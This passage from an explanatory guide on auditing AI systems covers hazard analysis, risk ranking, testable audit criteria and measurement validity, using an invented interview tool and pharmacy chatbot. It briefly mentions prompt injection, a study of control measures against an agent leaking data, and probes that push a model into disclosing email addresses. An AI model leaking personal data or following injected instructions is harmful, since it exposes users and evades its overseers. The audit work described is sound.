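| Speech recognition | Mishears a technical term | The score drops slightly | 4 | 6 | 5 | 120 |
| Upload | Loses the recording | The applicant has to answer again | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

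The team would deal with the detector's failure first, even though the detector fails less often than the speech recognition, because recruiters see only a score and an applicant who wants the job may not complain. The team would then rate the failure again with the new control in place.

The ratings are judgements, and another team might reasonably give the detector a 5 for severity. A more basic weakness is that someone has to recognise that the detector has failed. If the specification says that an answer ends after three seconds of silence, a detector that cuts off an applicant who pauses for that long is working as specified, and an engineer going down the list of parts could mark it as sound.

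### When every part works as designed

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, can find hazards that arise even when no part fails. It treats an accident as a control problem. The analyst starts by naming the losses to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them, then draws a diagram of who or what controls what. The diagram includes people as well as software, and shows the feedback each receives.

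The analyst then asks how each control action could be unsafe. It might not happen when it is needed, or happen when it should not. It might come too early, too late or in the wrong order, or it might stop too soon or go on too long. The analyst rewrites each unsafe action as a constraint that the system must meet to prevent it. The examples below are for one action of the invented tool, recording an answer.

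| Problem | Unsafe control action | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The software records nothing and scores the silence | It must not score an answer that it has not recorded |
| Happens when it should not | It records a flatmate before the applicant has started | It must not record before the applicant is ready |
| Too late | It misses the applicant's first words | It must be recording when it asks her to speak |
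| Stops too soon | It stops while she is trying to get a word out | It must not stop while she is still answering |

Finally, the analyst looks for why each unsafe action could occur. The software may stop too soon because sound is its only feedback, and an unfinished answer can sound the same as a finished one. The applicant knows she has not finished, but the tool gives her no way to signal it.

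The recruiter is also a controller, and one of her actions is rejecting an applicant. She acts too early if she rejects someone without hearing the answer. Her screen may show a score of 41 without indicating that the software ended the answer. An inventory of parts could easily miss this, because the problem is information she never receives.

Researchers have tried both methods on AI systems. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani et al., 2023) applied FMEA and STPA to text-to-image models at three stages: preparing data, combining the model with others, and using it. It found social and ethical hazards as well as technical ones, many of them in the interactions between models, users and development teams. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied STPA to a published scenario in which an AI company relies on control measures to stop an agent from leaking data.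 It found causes that a less structured analysis might have missed.

Because these are case studies, they show that the methods can find hazards in AI systems, but not how many hazards the methods miss. STPA also requires the analyst to answer at least forty questions for ten control actions before looking for reasons, so an assessor with little time might use it only for the decisions that affect people most.

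### Which risks come first

Either method can produce more risks than an audit can test, and assessors usually rank them by probability and severity. The AI Act defines risk as a combination of the two, and the draft standard does the same. *AI Risk Management* adds that probability includes both exposure to the hazardous situation and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. For the interview tool, that gives:

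P(rejected unheard after a cut-off) = P(cut off) × P(rejected unheard, if cut off)

As with expected risk, a low probability across all applicants can hide a high one for a small group. If the tool cuts off only the ten applicants in 1,000 who stammer, and recruiters reject half of them without hearing them, the probability of being rejected this way is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.5% across all applicants but 1 × 0.5 = 50% for those who stammer. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) makes such differences easier to see by treating exposure and vulnerability as separate factors, alongside the hazard and the response to it.

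Multiplying severity by probability also works badly for rare disasters. Suppose a pharmacy rates its chatbot's risks from 1 to 5. A fatal overdose gets 5 for severity and 1 for probability, so it scores 5. Slow replies get 2 and 4, so they score 8, and the pharmacy would work on them first. The ratings only put harms in order, but multiplying them treats a fatal overdose as just two and a half times as bad as a slow reply. With rare harms, the probability may also be little more than a guess.

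The reversibility of a harm also matters. The pharmacy can refund a customer whom the chatbot overcharged, but the employer cannot easily give an applicant a job that someone else now holds. A two-axis grid omits this difference unless the assessor includes it in the severity rating.

Rights are also hard to quantify. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) contrasts the Act's quantitative formula with its qualitative idea of harm, which extends to rights such as human dignity. The draft standard distinguishes absolute rights, which nobody may ever limit, from qualified rights, which the law allows others to limit under certain conditions. Violating an absolute right is unlawful even if the violation was unlikely. For a qualified right, the main question is whether the interference is legally justified, and a score from 1 to 5 does not show that. The draft does not require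 a number for severity and leaves providers to set their own criteria for acceptable risk.

Assessors can avoid much of this trouble by sorting risks by severity first and using probability only to order harms of similar severity. They can also estimate probability for the group most at risk and rate irreversible harms as more severe. Far-fetched catastrophes could then fill the top of the list. The hazard-to-harm chain gives some protection, because an assessor can move a catastrophe down if nobody can describe a believable course of events leading to it. The child's overdose would stay at the top, because it only requires a parent to mention the child's age early in a long conversation.

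### Keeping a record of the rest

An assessor may remove a risk from the list because it cannot occur in this system, because it seems minor, or because nobody knows how to test for it. If the assessor deletes it without recording why, a reader of the audit report cannot tell which of these reasons applied, or whether anyone considered the risk. The auditee also has an incentive to exclude risks that its system would fail on, and a written reason gives the auditor something to challenge.

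Galdon Clavell and colleagues report such gaps openly. They have worked out tests for leaks of personal data, but their entry on these leaks also lists a mechanism that still has no test, the mixing of data between customers. They found that their taxonomy covers seven of NIST's twelve areas directly, four partially, and one, intellectual property, not at all. They advise users to turn to another framework for intellectual property, since a forced match would give a false impression of coverage.

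The draft European standard provides a place for these decisions in the risk management file, which holds the records that the risk management process produces. A useful entry records who is at risk, why the risk was set aside, who decided and what change would reopen the question. For example, the invented employer might set aside the risk to flatmates whose voices are recorded, because the vendor deletes all recordings after 30 days. If the vendor later wants to keep the recordings to train its software, the entry shows the employer that it has to reconsider the risk to flatmates.

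## How does a risk become a requirement with a test?

The hypothetical interview tool can treat a pause as the end of an answer, and a recruiter may then reject an applicant who stammers without having heard everything she had to say. That risk is specific enough to test, but it does not yet oblige anyone to act. Someone still has to turn it into a requirement that an auditor can check against evidence.

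### Five steps

1. State the risk: who could suffer which harm, and through which mechanism.
2. Decide what must be true of the system, or of the people who run it, for the risk to be under control.
3. Choose something observable that shows whether it is true.
4. Choose the test or document that would reveal a failure.
5. Write one sentence that names who must do what, to which system, under what conditions, how often and with what evidence.

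The second step leaves the most room for choice. The risk would be under control if the software rarely ended an answer too early, if applicants could resume an interrupted answer, or if recruiters gave them another chance. Each leads to a different criterion. If the assessor starts with the software, "rarely" is more realistic than "never", because the software has to estimate from sound alone whether someone has finished.

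For the third step, the assessor could check whether the software ended an answer before the applicant had finished. That is a much more direct sign of the problem than a low score, which can have many causes.

The fourth step requires a test that could go badly. The vendor might have run the tool on 1,000 recordings of fluent speakers without a single mistake, but this test would have come out the same way if the software cut off everyone who stammers. A better test uses complete recorded answers from applicants who stammer, who have confirmed where each answer ends. The tester plays them to the software and notes where it would have stopped:

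cut-off rate = answers that the software ends too early ÷ all answers in the test

The assessor can now write an outcome criterion, which limits what the system does:

> Before any new version of the interview tool goes live, the vendor tests it with the employer's settings on complete recorded answers from applicants who stammer, and shows that it wrongly cuts off at most X% of these recordings. The vendor keeps the recordings, the version number and each result.

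The sentence is long because every part closes a loophole.

| Part | Wording | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The vendor | The vendor and the employer each assume that the other has run the test |
| Which system | Any new version of the tool | The vendor presents results from an older version |
| Conditions | The employer's settings, and complete answers from applicants who stammer | The vendor tests with a ten-second pause limit and sells the tool with a three-second one |
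| How often | Before each version goes live | An update undoes the improvement a month after the audit |
| Evidence | Recordings, version number and each result | The auditor sees a percentage and has to trust it |

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) explains that a successful test supports an audit conclusion only if the auditor can trace the test's conditions and evidence to the claim under assessment. For example, a good result on just any fairness test would not be enough to support a vendor's claim that "our tool is fair to people who stammer".

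The criterion also bars any version that exceeds the limit from going live. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends decision rules like this for health software, where a result might block a release, trigger further review or start an incident response. The value of X needs its own justification, and applicants may want a lower number than the vendor does.

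### A criterion for what people do

Even a tool that meets this criterion will cut off some applicants. They lose their chance only if a recruiter then rejects them without hearing them out, so the assessor can also address what the employer does after a cut-off.

Going through the steps again, the assessor decides that nobody should lose a job because the software interrupted her. Applicants may be reluctant to complain, so a routine question after every answer would probably reveal more cut-offs than a complaint form. This leads to a process criterion, which sets out what people must do:

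> In every hiring round, the employer has the interview tool ask applicants after each answer whether they had finished. If an applicant reports that they had not finished, the employer offers them a new recording or a live interview before a recruiter may reject them. The employer keeps a dated record of each report, offer and decision.

An employer could follow this procedure on paper while its recruiters ignore the second recordings. The AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020) warns that looking only at processes can encourage "fig leaf behaviour", especially from large companies with well-staffed compliance departments. The group, led by the German engineering association VDE and the foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, recommends setting requirements for both the system and the process.

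Auditors can also look for signs that a process changes decisions. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) suggests testing a company's safety framework by looking for documented cases in which it stopped or materially changed a decision. For the employer, the auditor would look for applicants who reached the next round because of a second interview. If 60 applicants accepted the offer of a second interview and none advanced, the auditor should ask whether anyone watched the new recordings. If only two had accepted, the same result would be weak evidence of a problem.

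An auditor can also check the two criteria against each other. If the vendor's test finds almost no cut-offs but hundreds of applicants report them, the test recordings probably differ from real interviews.

### Starting from controls

Many organisations already have a list of controls and may be tempted to write their criteria from it. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (2026), a framework for the continuous assurance of AI agents, shows what this can look like in its worked example, where four weighted tests provide the evidence about leaks of sensitive data. One checks that an audit log captures every interaction with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Another checks that the organisation has active controls to stop staff from sending data to outside AI tools.

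A complete log helps investigators find out what leaked and when. But a good result on this test does not show that leaks are rare, because the log would be just as complete if the assistant leaked data every hour. TAIP tests the system's behaviour more directly for another risk, prompt injection, in which someone slips instructions to an AI system to make it misbehave. Half the weight for that risk goes to simulated attacks before release.

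The same problem could arise with the interview tool. The criterion "the pause limit is adjustable" describes a useful control, but the tool could meet it even if the employer left the limit at three seconds.

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) reduces this danger by leaving controls until later. The catalogue, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, is for developers and auditors. It divides trustworthiness into six dimensions: reliability, fairness, transparency, data protection, safety and security, and the division of control between people and the system.

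The assessor first rates how much protection people need in each dimension as low, medium or high, according to the damage a failure could do. A dimension rated low needs no further work. Reliability can never be rated low, because if errors did not matter at all, a system with random outputs would do just as well. The interview tool would probably rate high for fairness, since it affects who gets a job.

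For the remaining dimensions, the assessor analyses the risks and writes objectives, which describe when the residual risk would be acceptable. The assessor then translates the objectives into criteria, with metrics and target intervals where possible. Controls come only after that, as part of the argument that the system meets the criteria. Poretschkin and colleagues call these controls "measures" and sort them by where they act.

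| Where the measure acts | Possible measure for the invented tool |
|---|---|
| Data | The vendor adds recordings of people who stammer to its training data |
| AI component | The vendor trains the detector to tell a blocked word from a finished answer |
| Surrounding software | A button lets the applicant resume her answer |
| Operation | The vendor reviews reported cut-offs every month |

Each measure requires documentation, a test report, a description of a process, or a combination of these. Monitoring the fairness of a system in use, for example, requires all three.

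The catalogue contains no universal thresholds, because a number that suits one application could be too lenient or too strict for another. Developers choose their own metrics and target intervals and justify them in detail. This makes the method flexible, but an auditor may spend much of the audit judging the developers' own justifications.

The outcome criterion for the interview tool limits the cut-off rate itself, because equal error rates across groups would not be enough. Poretschkin and colleagues list nineteen possible definitions of fairness, including false positive error rate balance. If "the answer has ended" counts as a positive result, a wrong cut-off is a false positive, and this definition requires the false positive rate to be the same for applicants who stammer and for everyone else. A tool that wrongly cut off 30% of answers in both groups would meet it.

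A system that misses a target interval can still pass the assessment. The assessor records the gap and may accept it if it stays within reasonable limits and the developer shows that a trade-off makes it unavoidable. For example, the vendor might argue that a longer pause limit would protect applicants who stammer but record more of their flatmates' conversations. In a criterion audit, a system fails if it misses a single condition, so the parties would have to settle this argument while writing the criteria.

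### Starting from values

Another approach begins with a value such as fairness and makes it more specific until someone can observe it. The AI Ethics Impact Group calls its version VCIO, for values, criteria, indicators and observables. A VCIO "criterion" is broader than an audit criterion. It is a heading, such as "assuring fairness during development", that covers several questions, called indicators. The observables are the possible answers to each question, from best to worst.

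Nobody can deduce the lower levels of the tree from the value alone. In the group's example, people want to manage a lake sustainably. They may agree that water quality matters, but those who drink the water want less phosphate in it than those who fish there, because fish depend on a food chain that needs some. Measuring phosphate precisely does not settle which use should come first. People have to argue about that, and they can use the tree to see where the argument belongs.

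*VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022) turned this idea into a detailed specification, VDE SPEC 90012. It covers transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability, and grades each from A to G, like an energy label. Under fairness, the criterion "assuring fairness during development" has seven indicators. The fifth, F1.5, concerns whether the developer has metrics for tracking fairness.

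| Grade on F1.5 | What the assessor finds |
|---|---|
| A | Several metrics that fully match the chosen definition of fairness throughout the system's life, developed with target and marginalised groups, and documented for the public |
| B | The same, without the public documentation |
| C | Several metrics that fully match the definition, developed without these groups |
| D | Several metrics |
| E | One metric |
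| G | No metric |

If the vendor of the interview tool tracked only the cut-off rate for applicants who stammer, it would get an E. It could improve its grade by adding metrics and developing them with people who stammer.

But the grade depends on how the vendor measures fairness, not on the results. A vendor could earn an A for measuring fairness well even if it found that its tool cut off 40% of answers from people who stammer. None of the other six indicators limits unfair outcomes either. The specification describes products and sets no minimum grade, so a buyer or regulator that wanted an audit criterion would have to add a required grade and, for this tool, a limit on the cut-off rate.

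The rules for combining grades introduce another difficulty. An A scores 0, a B scores 1, and so on up to 6 for a G. The assessor averages the scores of the indicators under a criterion and rounds the result to a whole number. A vendor with six A's and a G for having no fairness metrics would therefore get:

(6 × 0 + 6) ÷ 7 ≈ 0.86, which rounds to 1, or a B

The assessor then averages the criteria under each value in the same way. Fairness has two other criteria, on working conditions in the supply chain and on ecological sustainability, and all three count equally. A vendor that got a G for assuring fairness during development and an A for both of the others would get:

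(6 + 0 + 0) ÷ 3 = 2, or a C

Green electricity and decent working conditions for data labelers are good, but they do not help an applicant finish her sentence. A buyer who saw only the C for fairness could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

Hauschke and Hildebrandt partly fix this by letting some indicators act as anchors. A criterion gets a G if a negative anchor is graded G, and an A if a positive anchor is graded A. For example, a developer that can justify its claim that its dataset contains no personal data gets an A for protecting such data, whatever its other grades under that criterion. The specification does not mark F1.5 as an anchor. Making it a negative anchor would prevent good grades on other indicators from hiding a complete lack of fairness metrics.

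The averaging also fits poorly with the original framework. In 2020, the AI Ethics Impact Group described indicators as necessary conditions that "cannot be weighed against or substituted for each other". It allowed the observed values to compensate for one another, but included "killer" effects for when a value crosses an agreed boundary. Some of that idea remains in the negative anchors, but not in the ordinary indicators.

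A later paper, *Implementing AI ethics* (2025), also changes the tree by adding a level of principles between values and criteria. Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand add this level because a value describes something good, while a principle tells people how to act. They tried the revised tree on a robot that surveys radiological hazards and on a system that swaps faces for entertainment, and they argue that even a good template needs adapting to each use. An assessor of the interview tool would likewise have to replace "metrics for fairness" with something as specific as the cut-off rate.

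### Starting from a measurement

Galdon Clavell and colleagues criticise risk taxonomies that don't lead to measurements. They use leaks of personal data to demonstrate the method they follow at Eticas. This is the only risk for which they publish every step from the risk to a grade.

Turning a risk into a requirement with a test starts with a mechanism. In this example, the mechanism is disclosure, in which someone enters personal data into the model's context (the text it is working with) and the model later reveals the data to another person. A probe is a procedure that tries to trigger the mechanism under set conditions. The three probes here put increasing pressure on the model. The first asks for an email address, the second shows the model an example of such a disclosure before asking, and the third shows it three examples before asking.

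The metric is the disclosure rate:

disclosure rate = trials in which the personal data appears in the output ÷ all trials

Severity bands then translate each rate into a number from 0 to 5.

| Probe | Disclosure rate | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| No example of a disclosure | 0% | 1 |
| One example | 51% | 4 |
| Three examples | 84% | 5 |

The highest severity determines the grade, so the model gets an E, the worst possible. The auditor also labels the result "systemic", because two of the three probes reached severity 3 or higher.

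The rates are for GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4, and come from DecodingTrust, a public benchmark from 2023. They illustrate the method and don't show how current models behave. Galdon Clavell and colleagues also describe the benchmark as a stand-in for an audit of a deployed system, which might behave differently from a model tested on its own.

They keep the worst result because someone who wants the data will choose the prompt that works, so good behaviour on easier prompts offers little protection. The model leaked nothing when nobody pushed it, but it began leaking in most trials after a single example. The mean of the three rates, 45%, would hide that change, which is what a company most needs to know about before using the model. Eticas also calculates a separate rate for each type of personal data, since pooling them could hide one type that leaks badly.

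Keeping the worst result also means that adding a probe can lower the grade but never raise it, so a thorough auditor will tend to give lower grades than a careless one. Two grades are comparable only if the auditors used equally demanding probes. The pattern label helps a little by distinguishing a single bad result from a widespread problem.

The severity bands also involve judgement. Severity 5 starts at a rate of 60% for disclosure but at 30% for memorisation, in which a model reproduces personal data from its training material. The 51% in the table would therefore have counted as a 5 under the memorisation threshold. Galdon Clavell and colleagues treat memorisation more strictly because a user who enters data knows something of the exposure, whereas people whose details were in the training data may not know of it at all. They add that in regulated settings a single leak of identifying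 data may deserve a higher severity, whatever the rate.

These reasons are plausible, but they do not explain why the boundary is 60% and not 40%. The firm calls the bands a first calibration that it will refine with further cases. It does not publish the calibration for all other risks, which is part of what it sells. Outsiders can therefore repeat the calculation for this example, but they cannot see which numbers separate the severity levels for any other risk.

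An auditor could still use the approach for the interview tool. The probes could be recordings with pauses of one, two and four seconds. Suppose the tool cut the speaker off at 0%, 3% and 70% of these pauses, respectively. No attacker chooses how long the pauses last, but applicants with a severe stammer would repeatedly face the worst condition, the four-second pause.

The approaches lead an auditor of the invented tool to different places.

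| Approach | What the auditor might examine | Effect of one very bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Fraunhofer: risks, then criteria, then controls | The vendor's target for cut-offs, and the measures meant to achieve it | The assessor records a gap and weighs it against possible trade-offs |
| VDE SPEC 90012: values | How the vendor defines and tracks fairness | Good grades elsewhere can offset it, unless the indicator is a negative anchor |
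| Eticas: measurement | How often the software cuts off answers with long pauses | It determines the grade |

The measurement approach gives the most direct evidence of harms that testers can reproduce, such as a cut-off answer. It helps less with matters such as whether the vendor involved people who stammer in choosing its metrics, for which the VDE specification has ready-made questions. Fraunhofer's order of work suits both, because the assessor decides what must be true before looking at what the vendor already does.

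### Does the indicator measure the harm?

A good procedure can still produce a bad indicator. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) distinguishes a construct, which nobody can observe directly, from its operationalisation, the observable stand-in that people measure. Validity is the extent to which the operationalisation captures the construct. For example, a person's risk of reoffending is a construct. COMPAS, a risk assessment tool in the US justice system, operationalises reoffending as a new arrest within two years. But some people reoffend without being caught, and the police sometimes arrest people who have done nothing.

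Britain's Universal Credit benefits system shows how an indicator can fail even when the data is correct. The system calculated a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages received within a one-month period, which began when the person submitted the claim. Human Rights Watch reported that someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month. The system could then deny this person money for May.

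The software added up real payments correctly, so an auditor who checked only the arithmetic would have passed it. The mistake was the assumption that each one-month period would contain one month's wages. The interview tool relies on a similar assumption about time, that a person who has been silent for three seconds has finished speaking.

*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) divides the path from an idea to a number into four levels. For the interview tool, they might look like this.

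| Level | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Background concept: the broad idea, with all its meanings | Applicants who stammer do not get a fair hearing |
| Systematised concept: an explicit definition | The software stops recording before the applicant has finished her answer |
| Measurement instrument: the procedure for obtaining a number | Recordings marked with the true end of each answer, and a rule for comparing it with the software's |
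| Measurement | The software cut off 4 of 100 answers |

The levels separate disagreements about meaning from disagreements about technique. An applicant who knows nothing about software can object that the definition ignores the stress of speaking while being timed. She could not easily raise that objection if the definition existed only in the vendor's code.

The instrument also needs someone to mark where each answer ends. Wallach and colleagues discuss a similar choice for a study of demeaning language, in which linguists, members of the groups concerned or paid crowdworkers could label the texts. Crowdworkers would probably cost the least but might need more training. In the interview test, a hired listener could mistake a long block for the end of an answer, as the software does. The speaker is a better judge because she knows whether she had more to say.

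Agreement between listeners would not expose this problem, because two listeners who mistake every long block for an ending will agree with each other. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which examines the use of language models as judges, associates such systematic errors with poor validity and random errors with poor reliability.

Jacobs and Wallach describe seven kinds of evidence about validity. *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020) applies them to a measure of bias in search rankings and phrases several as plain questions. Similar questions can be asked about the cut-off rate.

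| Kind of validity | Question about the cut-off rate |
|---|---|
| Face | Does the measure look sensible, for instance to people who stammer? |
| Content | Does it cover every important way of losing part of an answer, such as recording that starts too late? |
| Convergent | Does it agree with the number of cut-offs that applicants report? |
| Discriminant | Does it also pick up something else, such as poor microphones? |
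| Predictive | Do applicants with interrupted answers get lower scores? |
| Hypothesis | Does the rate rise as pauses get longer, as one would expect? |
| Consequential | What will vendors do once a criterion depends on the rate? |

The last question matters because the vendor could easily cheat by never ending an answer. This would reduce the rate to zero, but the tool would go on recording applicants and their flatmates long after the interview. The audit therefore needs a second criterion that limits recording after an applicant has finished.

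The rate also counts recordings, while the harm happens to applicants. Suppose the software wrongly cuts off 5% of answers from people who stammer, and each interview has five questions. If every answer carries the same independent risk, the share of these applicants who lose part of at least one answer is:

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

In practice, cut-offs would probably cluster among people with longer blocks. Fewer applicants would then lose an answer, but some would lose several. An auditor can check for this by calculating the rate for each applicant as well as for each recording.

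The choice of recordings can change the result even more. For example, the tool might cut off 2% of answers from people with a mild stammer and 40% from people with a severe one. A test with 90 recordings of mild stammers and 10 of severe ones would then give an overall rate of 5.8%, while a test with 50 of each would give 21%. The vendor could meet a 10% limit by choosing the first set, so the criterion should specify the mix of recordings or set a limit for each group.

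Even a well-chosen indicator can lose its validity when the setting changes. Wallach and colleagues advise rechecking validity each time a measurement instrument is used in a new context. If the employer began interviewing in Finnish, or replaced its five short questions with a ten-minute presentation, the pauses in the old test recordings might no longer resemble those the software has to handle.

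## How detailed should a criterion be, and must it be pass or fail?

Suppose the invented pharmacy worries that a customer with chest pain will ask its chatbot which painkiller to buy, and that the chatbot will recommend one instead of telling him to call an ambulance. The pharmacy can test for this by sending the chatbot messages that describe emergencies. It still has to decide how precisely to word the criterion, and whether the auditor should mark it pass or fail or give a grade.

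### The case for pass or fail

ForHumanity's *Independent Audit of AI Systems*, an overview of its audit programme, argues for yes-or-no criteria because auditors are liable for the final report and will therefore presume non-compliance when a criterion is ambiguous. The pharmacy could fail the audit because nobody had defined an "appropriate" reply to a customer with chest pain, even if its chatbot handled emergencies well.

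This assumes that auditors fear liability more than losing a client. An auditor who hopes for another contract next year might give the pharmacy the benefit of the doubt instead. ForHumanity offers no evidence on which happens more often. Either way, the auditor decides based on self-interest rather than the evidence, and a clearer criterion would help to prevent that.

Ambiguous criteria appear even in professional schemes. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, reviews criteria for certifying compliance with the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law. Its *Opinion 16/2025 regarding the draft decision of the German North Rhine Westphalia* (2025) examined a scheme by the German certifier TÜV NORD CERT. One criterion required documentation "to a sufficient extent", and others called for "appropriate processes" without explaining what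 those were. The board wanted both terms defined, because auditors might not apply them consistently. The first criterion also showed how to fix this, because it required "sufficient notice" of changes and specified that this meant at least 14 days. The board required 26 changes to the scheme, according to PPC Land's *European board requires 26 changes to German data privacy certification* (2025).

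ForHumanity also wants criteria to be binary so that people can compare organisations that use AI, much as investors compare companies with audited accounts. If two pharmacies hold the same certificate, both should have met the same conditions. ForHumanity therefore doesn't allow certificates for partial compliance. Otherwise, a pharmacy could fail the one criterion about emergencies and still advertise a partial certificate.

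### Shall, should and may

ForHumanity's criteria are less uniform than "compliant or not compliant" suggests, because the auditee can satisfy them in different ways depending on the verb.

| Verb | Meaning | What satisfies the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Shall | A requirement, based on law or on the need to protect people, that ForHumanity considers feasible | Evidence that the auditee meets it |
| Should | A recommendation | Evidence that the auditee follows it, or a record that it has accepted the risk and why it finds the risk tolerable |
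| May | A free choice | A record of the choice, with its pros and cons |

Two pharmacies could both satisfy the criterion "The pharmacy should have a pharmacist read a random sample of the chatbot's conversations every week" even if only one of them does this. The other could instead write a memo stating that emergencies are rare, pharmacists are expensive and management accepts the risk.

The auditor can still answer yes or no in each case, but for the second pharmacy the auditor is only checking paperwork. The memo doesn't help a customer whose chest pain the chatbot has mistaken for a pulled muscle.

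ForHumanity makes a careless memo harder to write. It expects decision-makers to see an unbiased account of the trade-offs, and auditors to find minutes of the debate and a statement of the residual risk. These records also help anyone who later investigates an accident. However, the rule does not require the auditor to agree that the risk is tolerable. Since both pharmacies count as "compliant", a reader of the certificate would need a list of the recommendations that the auditee declined.

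A scheme can avoid the problem by using "shall" for serious harms. But ForHumanity uses "shall" only for requirements that organisations can feasibly meet, so a serious risk with no good remedy could end up under "should".

A criterion worded with "shall" still leaves room for judgement, because the auditor must decide whether the auditee has satisfied it *sufficiently*. ForHumanity gives auditors templates and thresholds for this decision, but as guidance, not as part of the criteria. The EDPB's *Certification criteria assessment* (2021), a draft for public consultation, warns against letting such guidance refine a criterion, since it would then become part of the criterion. If a threshold in the guidance regularly determines who fails, it would be more honest to put it in the criterion, where the auditee can see it and object to it.

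### What a grade adds

Grades could show how far a chatbot is from a criterion's limit and whether it is getting better or worse, which pass or fail results can hide. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot passes if it misses no more than 5% of the emergencies in a test. It missed 40% last year and 6% this year, so it failed both times despite a large improvement. A competitor's chatbot missed 1% last year and 4% this year, so it passed both times even though its miss rate quadrupled.

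Galdon Clavell and colleagues report that clients and regulators want to know the worst thing an auditor found and how bad it is. They grade a single risk by its worst result, as with the leaked email addresses. For a whole area, such as privacy, they start from the worst grade within it and adjust for how widespread the concerns are. A company can use this detail to decide what to repair first.

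Grades still have arbitrary boundaries. A scale from A to E needs four, and each separates results that are nearly the same. Grades can also hide a failure if good marks elsewhere offset it, as they can in the VDE specification. A customer who reads that a chatbot got a C for handling emergencies still does not know whether to trust it.

The EDPB makes a similar distinction between certification and a gap analysis. A gap analysis can use a checklist to give the organisation scores and suggestions. In certification, each item on the list also has a threshold that the organisation must reach. The threshold may vary with the context, as long as the criterion explains how.

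An audit can grade the evidence and still give a binary verdict. Under ForHumanity's rules, the auditor and auditee can agree that the report will also rate compliance as sufficient or mature. For example, ForHumanity's schemes call for a committee on algorithmic risk, but a small company can still pass if it gives the committee's duties to one officer who reports directly to top management. The auditor should note in the report that this arrangement is riskier and less mature, and the company has to disclose the risk.

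For the chatbot, the simplest version would be to publish "6% missed, limit 5%, failed". Readers get a clear verdict and can see how close it was. But the auditor has to resist the argument that 6% is nearly 5%, which is easier if everyone agreed on the limit before the test.

### Procedures and results

Process criteria and outcome criteria can both have a yes-or-no answer, but a yes means something different in each case.

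A process criterion requires that a procedure exists and that people follow it, but an auditor can easily check only that it exists. The EDPB suggests examining first whether the procedure would work as designed, and then whether it works in practice, for example by watching staff or checking a sample of cases. It criticises an example criterion about correcting people's personal data because an auditor could not tell whether to check that the records were accurate or only that they were "well formed". The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2018 on certification and identifying certification criteria* (2019) adds that documents alone are not enough for an assessment.

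A procedure can work as intended and still miss the harm. Suppose a pharmacist carefully reviews, within 24 hours, every conversation that the chatbot flags as an emergency, and the records are complete. She still never sees the dangerous conversations, because those are the ones in which the chatbot did not recognise the emergency.

Outcome criteria would catch this if the test included enough emergencies of the kind that the chatbot overlooks. They are weaker for rare failures. If a particular failure occurs in one of every 50,000 conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in 200 randomly chosen conversations is:

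1 − (1 − 1/50,000)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.4%

The result also holds only for the version the auditor tested. A process criterion can require a new test after each update and require the pharmacy to investigate accidents that no test predicted.

Auditees may find process criteria fairer, since a company can control whether its staff follow a procedure much better than it can control everything a language model writes. This concern is reasonable when nobody knows how to achieve the desired result, but it is a poor reason to drop an outcome criterion that a careful vendor could meet. The chatbot's mistakes affect customers however diligently the vendor worked.

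The two kinds of criteria help most when one supplies evidence for the other. If the pharmacist read a random sample of all conversations each week, including unflagged ones, she could also estimate how many emergencies the chatbot misses.

### How finely to divide a criterion

The EDPB distinguishes a criterion from its objective. "Privacy by design shall be implemented" can serve as an objective, but an auditor cannot check it as it stands. One criterion under it might require developers to test their software with anonymised or dummy data unless specified conditions for using personal data are met.

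An objective usually needs several such sub-criteria. The EDPB wants auditors to be able to check each one separately, because they have to link every failure to a specific criterion so that the auditee knows what to fix. It also advises caution in placing a general requirement above more specific ones. If the chatbot meets every specific criterion but the auditor still considers it unsafe under the general one, the pharmacy may not know what to change.

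Dividing criteria has a cost when an auditee must meet all of them. Suppose a pharmacy truly complies with 50 sub-criteria, and for each one there is an independent 2% chance that the auditor wrongly finds a failure. The chance of at least one wrong failure is:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

Auditors can reduce this risk by letting the auditee respond and by repeating doubtful checks. But adding more and more sub-criteria for precision can make the overall verdict less dependable, even if each check is good.

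Eticas divides risks so that each has one test method, and this rule is also useful for criteria. For example, Galdon Clavell and colleagues separate three kinds of bias. Unequal outcomes need statistical analysis, demeaning portrayals need an analysis of content, and bias that builds up over time needs long-term monitoring.

The criterion "The chatbot recognises emergencies, and a pharmacist joins the conversation within two minutes" would become two under the rule, because an auditor would need test messages for the first half and time records for the second. "The chatbot tells the customer to call an ambulance" and "the chatbot gives the correct number" could stay in one criterion, because the auditor would check both in the same replies.

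The rule depends on what counts as a different method. Eticas treats leaking personal data as one risk, although it tests disclosure and memorisation with different probes and data. Merging criteria can also conflict with the EDPB's wish that a failure show what to fix. If the combined criterion about ambulances fails, the pharmacy needs to know whether the chatbot overlooked the emergency or gave an old telephone number. To solve this, the auditor can record the two results separately under one verdict.

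Another way to limit the number of criteria is to apply only those that fit the system's use. ForHumanity's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT) Use Case Definitions* (2026), a draft, sorts AI for employment into fourteen areas, from job seeking to dismissal. Each area has its own criteria, and the auditee can mark areas outside the audit's agreed scope as "not applicable". The hiring criteria can therefore be detailed without burdening a company that uses AI only to schedule shifts. But the company also has a reason to define its use narrowly, so the auditor should compare its description with how employees actually use the AI.

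### Criteria that refer to local law

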